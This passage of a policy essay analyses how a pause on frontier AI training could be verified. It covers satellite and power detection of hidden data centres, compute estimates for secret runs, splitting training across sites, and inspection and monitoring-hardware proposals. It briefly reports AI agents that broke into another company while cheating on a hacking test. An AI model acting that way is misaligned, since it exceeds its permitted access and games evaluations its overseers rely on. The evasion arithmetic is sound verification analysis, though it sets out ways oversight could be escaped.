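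Scher is uncertain how well any of these measures would work and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Scher thinks whistleblower schemes and interviews would be straightforward to set up, but that some other measures, especially checks on how chips are used, first need a lot of research and development. The paper doesn't specify which research governments would forbid. That is a reasonable limit on its scope, but it makes the measures hard to compare. A ban on all new training would be far easier to check than a ban on "capabilities research", since the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable.

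### Papers, vacancies and people

Outsiders without access have to judge whether research has stopped from what researchers publish and where they work. The IAEA routinely studies open scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher suggests doing the same for AI. New papers on forbidden methods would be good evidence that someone was still doing the research, or had been until recently. But searching the literature would mostly catch people who weren't trying to hide their work.

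An absence of papers is much harder to interpret, because it can't show whether research has stopped or become secret. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that research on nuclear fission had vanished from American and British journals. He concluded that it had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build a bomb. He was right about the secrecy, but the papers could also have disappeared because the physicists had lost interest.

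Published papers are weak evidence of whether research has stopped. AI companies had become more secretive well before anyone proposed a pause. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 didn't give the model's size or explain how the company had trained it. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers for six months to protect its lead. After a real stop, papers already in review would keep appearing for months. And if governments adopted Scher's proposals to review papers before publication and keep algorithms secret, the number of papers would fall even where research was still legal.

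Job advertisements change faster, but they are not much better as evidence. A company that expects to pause for six weeks has no reason to dismiss anyone, and may still recruit safety researchers with much the same skills. A company that stops hiring may be short of money, or may be using AI systems for work it used to give to new staff.

Permanent staff departures are more informative. If most of a company's pre-training specialists took jobs in other industries, it would struggle to resume quickly, and former colleagues and new employers could confirm the moves. That might happen during a ban lasting years, but it is unlikely in a pause of weeks. It would be more worrying if well-known researchers left their jobs, stopped publishing and didn't say where they had gone. An intelligence service could keep track of most leading researchers because there are so few of them. One person's disappearance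 might only mean a career break, but if several dozen specialists in the same country disappeared within a few months, a secret project would be a likely explanation.

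## How large a hidden AI project could continue while the visible ones stop?

How far a hidden project could get during a pause depends largely on how many chips it could run before anyone found them. With eight chips, it could test ideas but not train a frontier model. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, estimates that outsiders could find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if the owners made no special effort to hide them.

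### Where the figure of 10,000 comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems:

1. stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules;
2. making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites;
3. finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight published proposals and found 15 kinds that address the first problem, 11 that address the second and 8 that address the third. They expect the first two problems to stay manageable even if dangerous models come to need far fewer chips. As a last resort, inspectors could cut the power to a monitored site, and governments could close the few factories that make the chips. But finding undeclared chips becomes much harder as sites shrink, so they expect an agreement to fail there first.

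| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 MW) | 1,000 (about 1 MW) | 100 (about 100 kW) | What outsiders need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nobody's permission |
| Aerial photographs | The same, in finer detail | The same | The same | Access to the airspace |
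| Electricity records | A steady load like a factory's or a cryptocurrency mine's | A steady load like a large hospital's | A load like those of millions of businesses | The supplier's help |
| Informants, permits and sales records | Many staff and documents | Fewer | Very few | Varies |

The limit of 10,000 chips is based mainly on satellite images. Joshua Clymer wrote a program that recognises data centres in them. In his test, it recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt per chip, so 10 MW would power about 10,000 chips.

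The paper attributes the result to cooling equipment. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 10,000 chips can fit into 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers looks odd on a site that small.

Four missed sites are too few to establish the program's detection limit. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be a third of the published one. Even a program that recognised half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time.

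Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a whole country. If the program mistook one ordinary building in a thousand for a data centre, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure comes from a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, also suggests that intelligence services could probably locate sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This is only mild support, because Koopmanschap and Barten based their three problems on that draft and the two figures may not be independent.

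A larger site may go undetected if its owner tries to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could fully rule out a concealed site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. They stress that this part of their analysis is uncertain.

Outsiders detect the cooling and power equipment, so the number of chips that fit under the detection limit depends on the hardware. By the figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so 10 MW would run fewer than 8,000 H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts that site at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW now and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. At those ratios, a 10 MW site would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents today and 23,000 in 2028. A halt in chip production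 would largely prevent that increase.

### What a hidden site could train

A well-run training job achieves around 40% of an H100's top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. In a year, 10,000 H100s could do:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The site would draw about 15 MW, at 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling.

Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need four years for a training run of that size, and one with 100,000 would need about five months. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 haven't published comparable figures. Fithian's estimate of the chips and time used to train GPT-6 Astra implies very roughly 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

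Better training methods would help a hidden project. Suppose they cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, slightly faster than Ho and colleagues estimated for language models. A project that has to fix its methods before it starts training may then finish sooner by waiting for better ones. For Grok 4 on 10,000 chips, with time in years:

total time = wait + 4 ÷ 3^wait

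The total is shortest, at about 27 months, with a wait of about 16 months and a run of 11 months.

| Model | 10,000 H100s, today's methods | 10,000 H100s, methods improve threefold a year | 100,000 H100s, today's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 4 years | 2 years 3 months | 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (very rough) | 12½ years | 3 years 4 months | 15 months |

These times cover only the final training run, and a real project would also need computing time for experiments. A pause would probably also slow improvements in methods. A cheater that took four years to reproduce a model from 2025 would gain little, so 10,000 chips look too few for a project that starts from scratch. With 100,000 chips, a hidden project could train frontier models while everyone else had stopped.

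A site too small to match the frontier could still break a strict agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a set size. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to reach. Another sets it at 10²⁵, which the same chips would reach in four weeks. MIRI's draft treaty sets it at 10²⁴, which they would reach in three days. Even 100 H100s, few enough to fit in a 12-metre container, could reach the lowest limit in under ten months.

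### Training spread over several sites

The calculations so far assume that all the chips are in one place, where they can exchange data quickly. Researchers at Google DeepMind have developed a training method that needs much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then shares its accumulated changes with the others a piece at a time. In his newsletter Import AI (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects this kind of training to arrive "by default", even though it is inconvenient for policies that try to control the technology.

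Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that developers will be able to spread the training of large models over many sites with very little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. The team chose this pessimistic assumption so that their conclusions would hold even if the technology developed in ways that made inspection harder. They still think that states could verify rules on what data centres compute after five years of serious effort, but not today.

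*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also treats scattered chips as part of the problem. It lists a separate goal of checking that nobody has hidden data centres or "large, decentralized collections of AI chips". The report covers only uses of thousands of chips for several months, so it leaves out the smallest projects.

If communication between sites didn't slow the work, ten sites with 1,000 chips each could do the same work as one site with 10,000, and each would need only as much cooling equipment as a hospital. But observers would have ten sites to find instead of one. Suppose they have an independent 5% chance of finding each small site in a given year. They would then have a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten. For a project with 100,000 chips split among a hundred such sites, the chance would be 99%, and shared suppliers or staff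 could lead observers to the rest. Splitting up is therefore more useful to a project with 10,000 chips than to one with 100,000.

### Chips, suppliers, electricity and people

Investigators can also start with the chips and try to trace them to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China, and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of these as well, which would leave about a million untraced. That puts a rough limit on the size of a hidden site, but a very high one, since a million H100s could do Grok 4's training in about two weeks.

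A count of AI chips based on legal sales would miss any that were smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing capacity. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000. Many of the smuggled chips may be doing ordinary commercial work.

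The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. It has published Plan A, a proposal for joint American and Chinese control of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the proposal, reports that the group expects the two countries to track down 98.5% of existing chips. The group calculates that a cheater with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage.

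But 1.5% of 20.2 million is about 300,000 chips, and if each matched an H100, they could repeat Grok 4's training in seven weeks. The decade therefore applies to a much more ambitious goal than training one frontier model. It also depends on how fast the hidden project could improve its methods. *Additional Research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about this modelling.

Tracing a chip to its owner doesn't show where the owner keeps it. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 AI computing clusters, but it captured only 10–20% of the world total in early 2025. Epoch AI calls its coverage of Chinese companies "particularly poor". Many owners of the missing sites had published too little for outsiders to notice them, without necessarily trying to hide them. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns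 that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing. A 100 MW site is ten times the size at which Clymer's program began to miss sites, so public analysts may overlook places they could recognise if they knew where to look.

Suppliers' sales records can narrow the search, because a 10 MW site needs chillers, transformers and network equipment as well as chips, and most of these come from companies that keep accounts.

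Electricity records are useful where the supplier cooperates, because a data centre draws much the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. However, a steady draw of 10 MW does not prove that a site is used for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres above that size worldwide, and many factories have a similar pattern of use. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW.

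Two kinds of evidence together can narrow the search much more than either alone. Suppose satellite images and electricity records each wrongly flag 1% of ordinary buildings. Among 100,000 such buildings, each would give 1,000 false leads. If the errors were independent, only ten buildings would be on both lists. In practice there would be more, because a building with large chillers also tends to use a lot of electricity around the clock.

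People may be the best source of information about a site that looks ordinary. Three of the six methods in Baker and colleagues' report rely on them: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues consider these the easiest to start using but call the effectiveness of each "unclear". Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

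If each of 500 people who knew about a project had a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, there would be a 99% chance that outsiders heard about it that year. With 50 people, the chance would be 39%. But 1% may be far too high for a closed state. The first senior defector from the Soviet biological programme reached the West only after its employees had done several hundred thousand person-years of work, although many of them may not have known what they were working on.

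### How well intelligence agencies have counted weapons

Intelligence agencies can combine all this evidence with secret sources, but they don't publish how well they can find data centres. Their past weapons estimates give some idea of their accuracy.

In the late 1950s, before satellites properly covered the Soviet Union, American agencies expected it to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Bird recalls in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA publication, that new estimates given to President Kennedy in 1961 showed the supposed Soviet lead to be a myth. The Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles ready to fire.

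The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allows a more detailed comparison, because the Soviet Union had to declare its missiles and destroy them in front of American inspectors. The Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* printed the publicly known numbers when the two countries signed the treaty. The figures for missiles destroyed are the usual published totals.

| Soviet missile | Public figure at signing | Destroyed by 1991 |
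|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | 441 | 654 |
| SS-4 | 112 | 149 |
| SS-12/22 | 110–120 | 718 |
| SS-23 | 20 | 239 |

The gaps look larger than they were because the two columns count slightly different things. The 441 figure matches the number of SS-20 launchers an American official gave two years before the treaty, in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet SS-20 Force Not Cut, U.S. Asserts*, while the missiles destroyed included spares in storage. The Soviet Union declared 405 SS-20s as deployed, which is close to the American count of launchers.

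The size of the whole Soviet force still surprised American officials. Based on intelligence about deployed missiles, they had expected about four Soviet warheads for every American one, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Warheads Data Incomplete, U.S. Feels* (1987), but the Soviet figure was nearly six to one. With about 500 American warheads, that meant some 2,900 Soviet warheads instead of the expected 2,000, so the Americans had foreseen roughly two-thirds of them. Harahan, in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, records that the last of the 654 SS-20s was eliminated in May 1991.

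American intelligence was good at counting large launchers at known bases, but much worse at counting stored missiles. Storage matters less for AI, because chips can't train a model until they are switched on, and then they use power and give off heat. But observers know what a missile base looks like, whereas a site with 10,000 chips could be in almost any kind of building. The Iranian plants at Natanz and Fordow, which stayed out of public view for about two years or more, are probably a better guide to how long such a site could remain hidden.

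### How much further a cheat would have to go

Whether two years is long enough for a cheater depends on how advanced AI is when the pause begins. Some advocates of a pause want to hold AI below the level of today's best models, so that a cheater would have further to go. They take the idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was meant to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that inspectors would have time to notice a breach and governments would have time to respond. The starting point matters a great deal with uranium, because enriching it to reactor grade takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach bomb grade.

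The last stage of development may go even faster, because the models that a pause permits could help build their successors. A violator with a permitted model's weights could also train that model further instead of starting from scratch.

The table below tests the argument on a hidden site with 10,000 H100s, using three guesses at how much more training would make a permitted model dangerous. It assumes that observers have the same chance of finding the site each month.

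| Training still needed | Time it takes | Chance of finishing unseen if observers have a 5% chance a month | If they have a 20% chance a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | Under 1% | Almost none |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 9½ months | 61% | 12% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 weeks | 95% | 81% |

Better searching makes the most difference in the middle row, because even slow observers will almost certainly find the site of a hidden project that needs eight years, and observers four times as good will usually still be too late to catch one that needs four weeks.

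Governments also need time to act on what they learn. The United States had been gathering intelligence on North Korea's enrichment for four years before diplomats confronted the country in 2002. Suppose governments need six months to agree on a response and carry it out. If a training run takes nine and a half months, a discovery then helps only if it comes in the first three and a half. With a 20% chance of discovery each month, the cheat has a 46% chance of getting through those three and a half months undetected, nearly four times the figure in the table.

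A site with 100,000 H100s would compute ten times as fast as one with 10,000, so it would take about four weeks to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty says that outsiders could locate large data centres in "days or weeks", so they might find the site shortly before or shortly after it finished.

The argument for a lower level is reasonably strong but hard to turn into a rule. Nobody knows how much computation separates today's models from one that could, say, improve itself without human help. If GPT-6 Astra is already close, a pause at its level would leave very little time, and governments would have to withdraw models that people already use. They couldn't withdraw models whose weights are public, such as GLM-5.2, so anyone breaking the pause could start from those.

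A higher level also reduces what a cheat gains over its rivals. If everyone may use a model nearly as good as the forbidden one, building the forbidden one gives the cheat only a small lead. This is a good reason to choose a higher level if the main fear is that a rival will pull ahead. Keeping that lead small doesn't help if the forbidden model would be dangerous to everyone, whoever built it.

A cheat might also break the agreement openly. The suggestions for further work on *Plan A* include an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the chips that such an agreement leaves in monitored data centres "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, the chips' owners could quickly use them for the forbidden work. Colossus 2 alone could do 10²⁷ FLOP in about 26 days if all its chips could work efficiently on one job, compared with eight years for the hidden site. Rivals would probably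 know within days that Colossus 2's owner had broken the agreement, but they would have less than a month to respond.

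## What would make the unseen activities checkable?

Outsiders can confirm from a distance that a known data centre has shut down, but they can't see what a running one is computing. Governments that want to confirm a pause on training or research could widen the pause to ban things outsiders can already see, but that would stop more useful work. Alternatively, they could negotiate access for people or instruments that can detect more, which would expose more secrets.

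### Why a ban is easier to check than a limit

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the two sides had agreed in outline to a limit instead, with each keeping 100 warheads on the longer-range missiles, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones at home. In July 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to give those up too.

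A single missile or test flight was a breach of the ban, but under the limit, someone who saw an SS-20 missile in Siberia would have had to work out whether it was permitted. The Soviet Union would also have kept crews, spare parts, test flights and perhaps a production line for its legal missiles, and any of these could have supported illegal ones.

Suppose a country is allowed to keep 100 missiles but secretly keeps 120, and observers have a 5% chance of spotting each one. They would expect to see six instead of five, and would probably not notice the difference. If the country is allowed none and hides 20, observers have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing at least one, which is enough to show a violation.

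The United States had demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site, but dropped that demand in August 1987, when a complete ban seemed likely. The remaining inspections were still extensive. Inspectors began work in July 1988, less than seven months after the signing. They checked the declared stocks, watched the missiles being destroyed, and could visit listed sites at short notice for 13 years.

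Up to 30 Americans could also live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, because the factory still made a permitted intercontinental missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. They measured and X-rayed what left the factory and occasionally opened a container. Even a complete ban required close access where a forbidden object resembled a legal one. AI training likewise resembles other work on AI chips.

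The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a cruise missile beyond the treaty's 500-kilometre limit. Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the treaty among several abandoned agreements that had made East–West competition more stable and predictable.

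### Widening an AI pause

The widest pause would switch off whole data centres. Strong heat from a declared site would then indicate a breach, and anyone who bought thermal satellite images could look for it. But the shutdown would also stop all useful work at the site, including services for customers and experiments by safety researchers.

Governments that agreed on a pause in a hurry might have to accept much of this cost. In August 2026, a week after AI employees published their letter on pacing, the group behind Plan A released the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It tentatively suggests that unprepared countries might each have to shut down most of their AI chips for a time.

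If 90% of the world's estimated 15 million H100-equivalents were shut down, the rest could still complete about 12 training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's in a year. Inspectors would therefore still have to visit the remaining sites, but they would have far fewer sites to visit.

The group's simplest proposal for the United States alone would cost less. The government would require AI companies to use their chips only to run models for outside customers, and to leave any spare chips idle. Companies could keep earning money, but they would have no chips for training, research or their own staff's AI assistants.

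The customer rule would change nothing visible from outside the building, because the chips would stay busy. An auditor inside would check that all chip time matches a customer's request and treat any that doesn't as a breach. That is much easier than deciding whether each job is training, research or something harmless, which a ban on training alone would require.

A company could get around the rule by having a friendly customer ask the model to attempt thousands of practice tasks, grade the answers and sell them back as training data. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. This ban is harder to check, because a company could store the data and use it after the pause. The group also expects engineers to keep making models cheaper to run.

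| What the pause requires | What counts as a breach | Who could see it | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier training | A training job among other jobs | An employee or inspector | New models |
| All computing serves outside customers | Any job that no outside customer ordered | An employee or auditor | New models, safety experiments, the company's own use of AI |
| The whole site is off | Heat or a large power draw | Buyers of thermal images, the electricity supplier | Everything the site does |

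The AI Futures Project regards the full customer rule as a stopgap. Later, companies might have to give 70% of their computing to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for improving their models. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 5% would be 50,000, enough to repeat the training of Grok 4 in about nine and a half months. Auditors would again have to check a limit and measure how much computing went to each purpose.

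Auditors would find it very hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so the group would have companies publish the results and nearly all the code from the chips set aside for safety research. A company that used those chips to get ahead would be giving its discoveries to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of their safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

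### People inside the company

An employee can report a breach without a treaty or any equipment. The AI Futures Project thinks whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to check the customer rule if the penalties were harsh. A broad rule makes reporting easier, because any engineer who saw a training job would know it was forbidden. During OpenAI's August pause, an engineer would have had to know whether the job counted as "deployment-focused".

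A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some AI staff who report catastrophic risks, but breaking a promise to pause does not necessarily pose such a risk.

Staff may not feel safe speaking. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees over their handling of sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If they are, their silence is weaker evidence that a pause is holding, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

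An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company temporarily. Until this autumn, evaluators mostly tested models that were nearly ready for release. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests so close to release miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model or using it internally.

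On 12 September, Amodei promised to give evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a voluntary White House accord on outside auditing.

Anthropic has gone further so far. It first chose Accenture, a consultancy that it pays and already ran a joint business group with, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against such ties. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its findings. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its assessments.

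OpenAI first published its own principles for assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these principles include time for the company to fix problems before the findings come out. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
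| METR | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and test the company's monitoring | Records and saved versions of the model from the selected run |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings to monitor and debug training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

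ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe these tasks, none of which is to confirm a pause. Goodfire would be the most likely to notice a broken pause because it monitors training as it happens, but it could miss runs it doesn't monitor.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the staff's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI says assessors can ask to meet staff it hasn't already approved and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet.

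These restrictions would matter a great deal in a pause. An assessor who could read employees' everyday messages would soon discover a large forbidden training run, but one who saw only selected files could miss it. Apollo Research may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm information, which would be a warning sign during a pause.

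Anthropic's arrangement could be useful sooner, because its delay to pre-training is under way. A METR team that can see what employees see should be able to tell whether a large pre-training job has started. Confirmation from METR in January that none had would be better evidence than the company's own statements and filings. But Anthropic describes METR's task as assessing risk, which need not include confirming the delay.

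Embedded evaluation is a small verification regime that each company negotiates separately and can end. It would do little to reassure a foreign government, since the company chooses the evaluators. METR has also assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, but without the companies' involvement.

### Inspectors from the other side

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers (5 August 2026), proposes "whole-lab inspection". Chinese inspectors would work inside American AI companies, and American inspectors inside Chinese ones. They could walk round the laboratories and data centres, question staff, and read company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything.

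Companies already log their experiments and the jobs they run on their chips, so much of the necessary record-keeping exists. To look for forbidden research, inspectors would start with the jobs that used the most computing and ask what each was for. They could also limit how long AI agents worked without supervision, or check which skills a post-training dataset was meant to teach. AI programs would search the records and pass suspicious items to people.

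A recent investigation shows how hard that last step can be. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, later spent six days in all at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they said had far worse judgement than human researchers. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

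Confirming a pause should be easier than explaining that attack. A run that uses 100,000 chips for months would be at the top of any list of jobs sorted by size, so inspectors would not need AI to find it. A small experiment on eight chips would be one job among thousands and could look like permitted work. Whole-lab inspection would probably work well for large training runs and less well for research.

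### Chip registers and monitoring hardware

Inspectors at the known AI companies would not find a project run elsewhere. To address this, MIRI researchers drafted a treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

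This is another wide ban. Someone who finds 20 unregistered chips in a warehouse doesn't need to know what they were computing, because having them there is already a breach.

The draft would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the upper threshold but only 18 days to reach the lower one. The cap on unmonitored chips would therefore do much more to prevent large runs than medium ones, and small experiments would remain possible. Partly for this reason, the draft also restricts research and would have inspectors check that permitted training runs use only approved methods.

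MIRI's draft gives inspectors continuous physical access to the monitored chips at first. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that this may leak sensitive information and that the agreement would give up America's technological lead, but they believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today.

Monitoring hardware would reach as many chips but is meant to reveal less. Harack and colleagues describe one system for checking a data centre's work without showing it to the other side:

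1. Devices on the network cables record a short digital fingerprint of the data that passes. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but nobody can later swap the data for something else without the mismatch showing.
2. The operator later takes the real code and data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together.
3. Computers there check that the material matches the fingerprints, then test whether the work obeyed the rules.
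4. Each country learns only the result.

Another version uses security features that some AI chips already have. Both depend on inspecting the hardware and then watching it, so that nobody adds a second, unmonitored cable.

Harack and colleagues estimate that a few months of focused work might be enough to design and build devices that sit outside the chip, though these are unproven at full scale. New features inside the chip would take longer. Ansari (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and concludes that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. He cites an estimate that a reliable on-chip meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough.

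By August, the engineering firm Amodo was building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The pilot copies network traffic so that a second computer can rerun the work and compare the results. Another company, Lucid Computing, was running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such devices and publishes its findings, including failures. Both firms have an interest in promoting the technology, and both pilots are far smaller than a working data centre.

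| Method | New verification regime? | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Protected whistleblowers | No | Now, with better protection once a law passes |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, but voluntary and private | Already under way, though not for checking pauses |
| Whole-lab inspection | Yes | Perhaps months after an agreement |
| Chip tracking and training limits | Yes | Perhaps months for new chips, longer for existing ones |
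| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Yes | Months to build, probably years to install everywhere |
| New meters inside the chip | Yes | About five and a half to eight years |

The estimate for whole-lab inspection assumes that governments could move as fast as they did after signing the INF Treaty. The treaty itself had taken six years of interrupted talks.

### Would human inspectors be enough?

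In a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues think that states would need years of preparation to verify rules on data-centre computing. According to AI Frontiers, human inspectors could check quite detailed rules now. The two views differ largely because they rest on different assumptions.

| Question | Harack and colleagues | AI Frontiers |
|---|---|---|
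| Where might someone train a large model? | Across many data centres, including small ones | Mainly at known companies, with chip records to expose other projects |
| Whose computing do the rules cover? | Also that of armies and intelligence agencies | That of frontier AI companies |
| Do inspectors have to protect secrets? | Yes, even very sensitive ones | Less, because the secrets already leak |
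| Can people provide the main evidence? | No, though they can provide a second check | Yes |

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed the worst, yet they agree that governments could set up checks that rely on people fairly quickly. They object to relying on people alone, because inspectors can be unreliable and create security problems. According to AI Frontiers, a slowdown doesn't depend on better technology but would give both countries time to develop it. Scher contributed to the Oxford report and also co-wrote, with three others, the MIRI draft, which proposes starting with inspectors and adding better hardware later.

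AI Frontiers is probably right that inspectors would be enough for a pause of a year or two on large training runs at known companies, because the rule would be simple and a breach would be large. The Oxford assumptions are more realistic for an agreement that has to last a decade, cover military data centres, and allow some training while forbidding the rest. A government could reasonably begin with inspectors, provided it didn't count on them alone to enforce the longer agreement.

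### What the inspectors might learn

Both positions depend on whether states would let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that reluctance to do so is the main reason rivals seldom limit their weapons. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but what inspectors learn may also help the other side attack it or overthrow its government. States can't reach an agreement if any inspection thorough enough to confirm compliance would also reveal too much for their safety.

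Their mathematical model first gives a condition for an agreement without inspections. With the discount for delay left out, a state will comply if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that fails. S is the value that the agreement saves and the cheat would lose. G is what new weapons would gain the cheat, compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying.

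For illustration, suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The right-hand side is then 4. If satellites and spies would detect 10% of failed attempts, the left-hand side is 1.9, so the state cheats. The detection rate has to reach about 33% before the state complies. If only inspectors can raise it that far, the agreement also has to survive what they learn.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that time covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself.

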